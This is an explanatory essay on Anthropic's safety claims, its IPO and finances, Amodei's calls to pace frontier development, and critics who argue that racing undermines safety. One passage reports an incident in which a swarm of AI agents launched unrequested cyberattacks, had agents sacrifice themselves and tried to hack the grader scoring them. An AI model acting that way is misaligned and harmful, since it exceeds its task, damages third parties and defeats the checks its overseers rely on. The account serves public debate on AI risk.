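# Anthropic's safety-first identity and its race at the frontier of AI

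## Anthropic and the safety claims it makes

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It builds Claude, a family of AI models that write text and code and carry out work on a computer, and sells access to them, mainly to businesses. Its safety-first identity is the claim, made to its staff, customers, investors and governments, that its purpose is to make advanced AI safe and that it will give up profit to do so. Anthropic also competes to build the most capable models, and since November 2026 it has been among the most valuable companies on the US stock market. Former employees, rivals and researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether its commercial success serves the safety purpose or undoes it.

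### The founding

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group and still run Anthropic, he as chief executive and she as president. Dario Amodei had been vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, earlier models in the series that led to ChatGPT.

Amodei described the break with OpenAI in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview from early 2025. He said that in 2019 and 2020 he and his future co-founders became convinced of the scaling hypothesis, which holds that fairly simple AI systems keep getting better at all kinds of mental work as developers train them with more computation and data. Models then cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and the group forecast that the trend would hold up to costs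 of $10 billion. They also concluded that, if so, the technology would matter enormously to economies and national security, and the people building it had better do it well. In Amodei's account, OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the hypothesis but did not take seriously the duty of care that followed from it. The group left at the end of 2020.

Other accounts are more personal. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, Amodei spoke of people who did not share his vision and whom he did not trust (reported in Business Today, 2026). Several former employees told Nolan (2026) much the same for the *Fortune* article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, and some added that conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. The reasons are compatible, and none of these accounts gives OpenAI's side. Amodei's interest in AI's risks does seem to predate any use Anthropic could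 make of it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) dates his work on the subject to 2016.

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Most of its first hires came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good.

### The frontier and its dangers

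The "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five such companies, all American until the Chinese firm DeepSeek caught up. The number is small because frontier models are expensive. According to the scaling hypothesis, more capable models take more computing power to train, and a company must keep training stronger models to stay at the frontier. The hypothesis that made the founders worry about AI therefore also implied that a place among its leading builders would cost billions.

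A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Writers on the subject reserve "existential" for the worst cases, in which humanity dies out or never recovers. Amodei names three routes to catastrophe: someone uses a model to carry out a cyberattack, someone uses one to build a biological weapon, or people lose control of the model itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he roughly estimated that if an unskilled person could do what now takes a doctorate in virology just by following a model's instructions, the number of people able to do such destructive things would rise from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

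Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. In ordinary development, people design the experiments, read the results and decide what to try next, so the pace depends on how fast they work. If models take over those jobs, each generation can take less time to build than the last, and people have less time to examine it before it helps build its successor. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on the practice.

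Anthropic's position on recursive self-improvement is awkward. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the AI industry commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A few weeks later, Amodei called for legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. The business plan and the call for limits can be reconciled if a law binds every company at once, but they are much harder to reconcile without one.

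### What it sells and how large it is

Charges based on usage made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and subscriptions about 20%, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a reading of the prospectus by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Nearly half of all revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude Code, which writes, runs and corrects programs with little supervision, drives heavy use. Business users without it spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter, while the top 5% of those with it spent about 20 times as much. Anthropic reported on its listing page that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. These customers pay for capable models, which ties the company's revenue to its place at the frontier.

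Anthropic took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). In the third it reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue for the nine months was about $33 billion. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter but returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, chiefly because of the price of computing capacity bought at short notice.

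It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing capacity and infrastructure. That is about 27 times its revenue for those nine months. Williams estimates that Anthropic will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to earn the money back. Obligations on this scale give the company a strong reason to keep growing, whatever its leaders intend.

The money to pay for them came partly from the stock market. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November 2026, listed an expected offering of 825 million shares at between $70 and $78. A day later the company set the price at $83 and raised the number to 980 million. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. With the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy, the offering came to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026)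 announced at its close, and $91.6 billion of that went to the company. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price in a private sale. The two sales totalled $119.5 billion before fees.

News reports often give a lower figure, $81.3 billion, which leaves out the banks' extra shares and the private sale. Even that was a record, well above the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, or 17% above the offer price. That price valued the company at about $1.76 trillion. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

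Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees. Together they hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, and each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### What the safety-first identity consists of

Anthropic presents itself as a safety company in five main ways, and they differ a good deal in how far they bind it.

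The loosest of Anthropic's safety claims is its stated mission. In its announcement of 20 November 2026, Anthropic described this as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Because the mission includes developing advanced AI, building powerful models is consistent with it. Whether Anthropic is fulfilling the mission then depends largely on what counts as responsible and who decides. According to experts interviewed for *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026), the company's arrangements give it wide leeway to choose how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

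Anthropic's mission has some legal weight because the company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes that duty and a less common arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so the corporate form alone does not distinguish Anthropic.

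Anthropic has also published commitments. The best known is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a voluntary policy that ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities and that the company has since revised many times. At the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in remarks recorded by NPR, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, taking as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure. He set no test that outsiders could use to check whether the company was keeping that promise.

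Anthropic also warns people about its own product more regularly than most companies do. In its 2026 prospectus, it told investors that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" without responsible development, and that its own safeguards might prove inadequate. This is weaker evidence of candour than a voluntary warning would be, because US securities law requires companies to disclose material risks to people buying their shares. Mowshowitz complained that the original filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

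Lastly, Anthropic asks governments to regulate it and its rivals. In his November 2026 essay Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments that companies would have to carry out;
- testing and auditing of models;
- embedded evaluators, meaning outside safety assessors who work inside a company with access like that of its employees;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
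- a slower pace of development at the frontier as a whole.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. Mowshowitz got the impression from the October prospectus that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Amodei's promise at the Nasdaq sounds less conditional, and his essay describes some first voluntary steps towards all five principles. It remains unclear how much Anthropic would do alone if it meant falling behind.

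### The tension, and three views of it

Amodei acknowledges a tension between Anthropic's focus on safety and its work at the frontier. His "race to the top" theory is that a careful company can lead its competitors to adopt its practices. In the November essay, he writes that this works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling the tension over six years, that it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. He rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

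This is a fair statement of the problem, but it does not settle which of the two effects is larger. If Anthropic's example makes every frontier company much more careful and its competition speeds up the arrival of dangerous models by only a month or two, the tradeoff looks worthwhile. If instead its influence is small and the speedup is large, the company has made the world less safe, however sincere its founders are.

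Anthropic believes that, on balance, its existence lowers the total risk from AI.

A second group of critics, many of them from the safety community, think that racing defeats Anthropic's purpose. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and left about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh accepts that the founding premise was sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but argues that people who are sure their company will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that the same reason makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was harsher, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler's account of their opinions is secondhand, but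 it does show how critical some former allies have become.

The third view is that the safety talk serves the business, by winning customers, staff and political favour or by bringing about rules that burden competitors more. The interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations put a mild form of this view to Amodei, saying that a cynic would call the mission marketing. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) covered a quarrel over regulation between Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and quoted a critic who said that Anthropic's conduct was not the "race to the top" of its slogan. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that the national transparency standard he favoured would also apply to Anthropic.

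Only the third view casts doubt on the founders' sincerity, and even it could be right if they are sincere, since a belief can be both honest and profitable. Asking whether they are sincere therefore does little to settle which view is right. The defenders and the safety-minded critics disagree mainly about whether, without Anthropic, rivals would have built equally strong models just as soon, and whether they would have taken fewer precautions. They also disagree about what the company does when safety would mean losing its lead. Amodei says it has repeatedly accepted that loss, while Zarkesh found the bar for any decision that risked falling behind disturbingly high. The dispute with the commercial critics is more about who gains from the rules Anthropic asks for, and whether it still supports them when they restrict Anthropic more than anyone else.

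## Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders have defended its place at the frontier in several ways since they founded it. The strongest version of their argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead.
3. When Anthropic shows that a careful practice is workable, its rivals take it up.
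4. The risk removed in these ways is larger than the risk Anthropic adds by speeding up the field.

The argument depends on the fourth premise but not the third. A company more careful than its rivals could still lower the total risk even if nobody copied it, provided that it sped up AI development only a little.

### What the premises assume

Amodei has argued for the first premise on technical and political grounds. In an earlier essay on AI's risks, he wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple, mostly data and computing power, that nobody could stop the technology or even slow it substantially. He argued that even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a public statement of its strategy, Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to powerful AI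 to take centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected rather than the ones it hoped for.

OpenAI and Google would almost certainly have kept building AI without Anthropic. But a company can still affect how soon AI arrives, and if it makes AI arrive sooner, the fact that AI would have arrived eventually does not excuse it.

An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, states the second premise in its usual form, that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to cede it to others who care less. It also advises some scepticism about Amodei's policy views, since he has a large financial stake in the company. CA23 (2026) lends the premise some support in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long pseudonymous critique, by granting that Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary use than OpenAI's do. But this concerns today's products,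 and the premise has to hold for much more powerful models too.

The second and third premises are also in tension. If rivals copied Anthropic's precautions, having Anthropic in the lead instead of one of them would matter less, which would weaken the case for staying ahead.

All of this depends on the assumption that care makes a large difference to the risk. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He argues that whether someone can use a model to build a weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. Whether people keep control of the model depends, in his view, on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back.

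Anthropic was less sure in 2023, when *Core views on AI safety* laid out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient and catastrophe is unlikely whoever builds the technology. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn the world so that it could stop building such systems. The company said it should act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had enough evidence to rule it out.

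The case for a careful company at the frontier is strongest in the intermediate scenario, where AI is hard but possible to make safe. If AI is easy to make safe, Anthropic's care gains little. If it is impossible to make safe, a careful company fails along with the careless ones, and its main value is the warning it can give. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe good operations and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify the strategy. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

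### How careful practice could spread

Amodei is most concrete about hiring. He writes in the November essay that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in it.

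This mechanism is plausible because skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a company that keeps losing them over a practice it could easily adopt has a good reason to adopt it. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite the practice to please their new employer, and rivals may then overrate how much it matters to recruits. The mechanism could still work at first, but rivals could drop the practice if they found that hiring did not improve.

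Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, but he gives no examples. A bank that has seen one developer's risk report might ask another developer for one, or a journalist might ask a company why it has not published one.

Published safety methods make it easier for other AI developers to be careful. A rival that would not have developed a method itself may still use one that somebody else has published. Anthropic tried to share safety methods without sharing its capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. According to *Core views on AI safety*, it generally did not publish that research because it did not want to advance the field.

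Safety research was never fully separate from commercial work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic defended such work as real safety research and suggested that methods that make models more valuable might encourage other developers to invest in safety. Methods with a commercial payoff probably do spread fastest, but that payoff can also bring more money and more competitors into the field.

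The remaining arguments concern influence on the public and governments. Amodei argues that publishing detailed analyses of risk improves society's oversight of the industry. CA23 calls commercial success "extremely useful for policy influence" and says Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

Amodei compares these pressures to Adam Smith's invisible hand and writes that people underestimate them because they are often implicit and decentralised. He may be right, but such pressures are also hard to check, because a company that changes its policy after losing recruits is unlikely to say why. Public cases are easier to trace. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman replied in a post that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

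All the commercial mechanisms are limited in the same way, because they favour practices that would hurt a rival less than the loss of staff, customers or reputation it would suffer by refusing. Publishing a report or giving an evaluator access may well be such a practice. Delaying the training of the next model by six months probably is not, because a rival that refuses to delay gains six months on everyone who does.

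### From following the leaders to leading them

Anthropic's argument for leading the frontier came late. According to Zarkesh, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then adopted a strategy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh joined after the early years, but Anthropic's actions at the time are consistent with this account.

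Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun offering Claude to users, saying that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. The essayist Gwern, who discussed Anthropic's release policy with Amodei in October 2022, understood it as building frontier models for research, releasing only second-best ones, and waiting for somebody else to move first. Some employees have since said that this was a priority at the time but never a commitment.

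If Anthropic follows its rivals closely rather than setting the pace, it gets most of what it needs for research and does little to speed up the field. The fourth premise is then easy to satisfy.

In *Core views on AI safety*, the reason for being near the frontier was research. Anthropic gave four grounds for thinking that safety work needs the largest models:

- Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
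- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were debate, in which models argue against each other, and Constitutional AI, its own technique for training a model with feedback that an AI system gives according to written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

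Anthropic added that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because a company must develop a model itself to study its inner workings or retrain it. It admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, since research meant to improve safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the ones that mattered.

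These are good reasons for Anthropic to have a frontier model, but weaker reasons to sell one, and weaker still to sell the best one, since Anthropic once trained Claude and held it back for months. Its research depends on sales mostly because the next model is expensive to train.

Anthropic also said little about rivals in its 2023 statement. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs tools for thinking, objected in his notes on the statement that Anthropic did not discuss how its actions would affect other companies or why they would pay attention to its safety work. He also found no discussion of the incentives to accelerate that Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would face.

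By 2026, the argument had come to centre on influencing rivals. In an October reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei said he had learned repeatedly that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. The November essay clarifies that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

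CA23 infers almost the opposite from Anthropic's conduct. It argues that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and then plans to pause and use its lead for safety research. The lead would then be valuable because it gave Anthropic time for that research, regardless of any example it set. CA23 expects that Anthropic would have less than a month.

The newer argument needs stronger evidence than the older one. A company that follows only has to show that it learns something useful and does little harm, but one that leads sets the pace for others, so it has to show that the extra influence it gains outweighs the extra speed. Amodei has relevant experience because he has watched rivals respond to Anthropic as its position in the field changed. But he has not set out cases in which they ignored a practice while Anthropic was behind and copied a similar one once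 it was ahead.

### Why Amodei now wants a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei changed his position on how fast companies should develop AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's approach until then as a "middle way". He writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tried to build carefully, succeed commercially and get companies to compete on safety. He now thinks companies must also improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

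Amodei gives two reasons. One is that recursive self-improvement has made AI progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He fears that, if unchecked, this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes part of this worry, citing the group's own research against the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. But Amodei's argument requires only that models improve faster than people can test them.

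Amodei's other reason is an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By his account, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that scored its performance. The damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not base these dates on a calculation. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this incident had been its own.

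Amodei still thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to align them with what people intend would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he writes, are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. He believes one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research.

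This fits the 2023 argument that safety research needs powerful models. It also means that speed has greater downsides now than it used to. If time to study advanced models is valuable, a company that shortens the period between useful models and dangerous ones loses the time that matters most.

By "pacing" Amodei means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it, without halting training or technical progress. Anthropic immediately committed to outside evaluation, but limits on the rate of progress are to come from coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and then from whatever agreement is possible with authoritarian states. He argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do the necessary work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. His case therefore no longer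 relies on the race to the top alone. By November Anthropic had gone a little further on its own by delaying a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Amodei still rejects a general pause for the same reasons he began building AI. He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects it to bring great benefits, especially in medicine, and he believes developers can build it safely.

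Anthropic's position on pausing is slightly more open. In a June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement, quoted by the Internet Governance Project, it wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Wanting that option is consistent with opposing its use today. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic also argued in the report that a pause by one company would accomplish much less than a joint one. It wrote that a meaningful slowdown would require agreement among several well-funded developers in several countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes this passage and describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

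*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this reasoning ignores many of the effects a pause by Anthropic alone could have. For example, if rivals copy a leading company's precautions, as Amodei's theory holds, some might copy a pause, or governments might take it as a signal and impose one. The best reply is that competition discourages rivals from copying a practice that requires as much sacrifice as a pause. That is reasonable, but it implies that the race to the top is weakest where precautions require the most sacrifice.

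### A worked example

A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that AI built by Anthropic's rivals has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that AI built by Anthropic has a 6% chance. Suppose also that Anthropic holds 30% of the frontier, meaning a 30% chance that its model decides the outcome, and that its example cuts its rivals' risk from 10% to 9%.

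The total risk is 10% without Anthropic and 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 9% = 8.1% with it. Anthropic's entry into the field therefore lowers the total risk only if the acceleration it causes adds less than 1.9 percentage points.

| Assumption | Total risk before acceleration | Acceleration must add less than |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is safer and rivals learn from it | 8.1% | 1.9 points |
| Anthropic is safer but rivals learn nothing | 8.8% | 1.2 points |
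| Anthropic is no safer and rivals learn nothing | 10% | 0 points |

In general, if rivals' risk is *r*, Anthropic's is *a*, its share is *s* and its example cuts rivals' risk by a fraction *k*, overall risk falls by *s*(*r* − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*kr*. In this example, Anthropic's own care contributes 1.2 points and its influence on rivals 0.7. Its influence would contribute more than its care only if it cut rivals' risk by more than about 17%.

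The same calculation can compare leading with following. Suppose Anthropic would keep its 30% share as a follower, but its example would then cut rivals' risk by only a twentieth. The total risk would be 8.45%. Leading would lower this by 0.35 percentage points, so the extra acceleration from leading would have to add less risk than that. This limit is much tighter than 1.9 points, and it is the relevant one for a company that already exists and is deciding how hard to push.

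The sum assumes that Anthropic's models replace its rivals' models. If each developer carries a separate risk of catastrophe, another developer adds to the danger. With the rivals together at 9% and Anthropic at 6%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.91 × 0.94, or about 14.5%, up from the original 10%. Anthropic would have to cut its rivals' risk by more than half to bring the total back to 10%. Replacement is the better model if the first company to reach some critical level settles the outcome, and addition is better if many companies reach it and any one of them can cause the disaster. However, Amodei mentions a possible benefit that the sum leaves out, which is that well-built AI may be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

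Anthropic's influence on its rivals could also be harmful. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws other companies into both a race towards better practice and a race towards superintelligence. A company that feels threatened may test less before a release. If competition with Anthropic raised its rivals' risk by about 17%, that would cancel the whole benefit of Anthropic's own care, even before counting any acceleration.

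The effect of speeding up the field also depends on when it happens, which a single figure for acceleration doesn't show. Speeding it up in 2022 may have moved the useful years of safety research earlier without reducing their number, although it left governments less time to prepare. Speeding it up in 2026 is more likely to leave fewer of those years.

Finally, the calculation includes only catastrophes and leaves out AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who gives great weight to earlier cures might accept more than 1.9 points of added risk, while someone concerned mainly that a catastrophe could prevent future generations from existing would accept hardly any.

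## The case that racing defeats the safety purpose

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics agree with it that AI could kill everyone, and several of them accept that the company's founders meant well. But they dispute the reasoning that leads from this worry to building AI at the frontier, and they object to different steps in it.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI systems "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk above 10% within ten years. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, but he and Coxon agreed about the danger and only Coxon left, so a high estimate of the risk doesn't by itself decide whether someone should work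 at Anthropic.

The journalist Anderson Cooper then asked Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei answered that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic, but Coxon rejected this account almost immediately.

### The duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares tells the story of that interview as part of a wider complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Soares says he hears the leaders of AI companies make the excuse that they cannot stop the train but can race more safely than the competition. He says he has no confident answer to whether that makes it moral to build something that threatens everyone's life, or whether earning billions from it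 changes the answer. But he is confident that people who take it on themselves to build superintelligence also take on a greater responsibility to do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

He challenges Anthropic's first premise, that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, but he doesn't have to show that it is false. The premise is a prediction about what other people will do, and their choices depend partly on laws, treaties and how the leading companies behave. If Anthropic is building because of the race, it should be working harder than anyone to end it.

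Amodei can answer that he is trying, since he has called for a slower pace and laws to enforce it. Soares's standard is so demanding that no company could ever prove it had done enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives a more concrete standard. Anthony Aguirre, who runs this think tank on large-scale risks, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. Amodei has asked for legal limits on "full" recursive self-improvement, which is part of what Aguirre wants, but Anthropic has not stopped its own work in the meantime.

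Some people who fear AI don't think a careful company has to stop alone. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) criticises the idea that the only ethical course is to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. If nobody manages to arrange one, his Plan C is for the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts, and to use the time for alignment research with models on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation. He objects to giving up the chance to carry it out well for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

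People can agree about how likely a global pause is and still disagree about whether a careful company should stop racing, because they disagree about how much good it does among the leaders when there is no pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that things go well 95% of the time with a pause, 70% of the time without one if a careful company is among the leaders, and 60% of the time if none is. Suppose also that the chance of a pause is now 20%. If the careful company stops, it gives up its place among the leaders, so stopping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a pause by at least about 23 percentage points. But if having a careful company among the leaders improves the odds without a pause from 60% to only 61%, stopping needs to raise the chance of a pause by only a little over two points.

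Alexander's argument is a stronger reply to critics who are sure that a company must stop. It does not refute Soares, who leaves that question open.

### How much time a lead would buy

CA23 doubts that a careful leader would have time to do much good. According to CA23, Anthropic plans to pause for safety research, but the pause can last only as long as the company's lead, which CA23 estimates at less than a month. Under this plan, Anthropic would then let AI finish improving itself and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that prevents anyone from building dangerous AI afterwards.

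A month is at most a twelfth of the one or two extra years that Amodei hopes for. More research might get done in that month than in a month today, because AI systems would do much of the work, but people would still need time to check the results.

This objection does not dispute the second premise, that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. But care takes time, so a company with hardly any lead may be unable to act on its greater caution. CA23 concedes that the strategy is one of very few fully worked-out plans for reaching lasting safety, and that it might even be the best one if the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions turns out to be negligible. The second concession helps Anthropic less than it seems to, because if that risk were negligible there would be much less need for a safety company at the frontier.

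CA23 infers this plan from Anthropic's conduct. Amodei's public plan relies on several companies slowing down together. Under his plan, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI matters less than the gap between the companies that agree to slow down and the first one that refuses, which could be much longer than a month. But a joint slowdown requires the companies to trust one another.

### Distrust of rivals

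Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's reasons for leading have made this trust harder to build. The company justifies pushing the frontier largely on the grounds that it does not trust anyone else to lead. If its staff thought better of OpenAI or Sam Altman, Anthropic's own acceleration would be harder to defend on safety grounds, so the company has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh says individuals face the same pressure, because people who have built their identity on altruism find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. Zarkesh did not see the extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

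OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text after its first and largest stage of training. Companies guard these figures closely because they reveal how fast the underlying models are improving. If every developer published them, the industry would have a common measure for agreeing on a pace. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch, because OpenAI had no assurance that anybody would reciprocate. Zarkesh also admits that OpenAI may expect a limit based on this measure to suit its own competitive position, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. The worry is that Anthropic will find a reasonable objection to every such proposal, and that even its own staff won't be able to tell how much of the objection comes from the company's interest in staying ahead.

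Zarkesh also rejects the fourth premise, that Anthropic removes more risk than it adds, and says the company has sped up the race in three ways. It has pushed the frontier forward itself. It has helped Chinese developers, who use distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). And it has pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh thinks competition has weakened Anthropic's own precautions too. The company decided to stop offering business customers zero data retention, then reversed the decision. Under that arrangement, it keeps no record of how those customers use its models, which makes misuse harder to detect.

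As a former team leader, Zarkesh is a good witness to how people at Anthropic reason, but a weaker one to the company's total effect, which nobody can observe from the inside. The letter doesn't estimate how much sooner dangerous models will arrive because of Anthropic. A company with an incentive to distrust a rival may also be right to distrust it. And distrust has not prevented every kind of cooperation. Trent noted that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all agreed with Amodei's September call for a slower pace within hours of his making it. But agreeing to a principle is easy, and Zarkesh doubts whether Anthropic would accept a particular limit that made it lose its lead.

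### The MisAnthropic Statement

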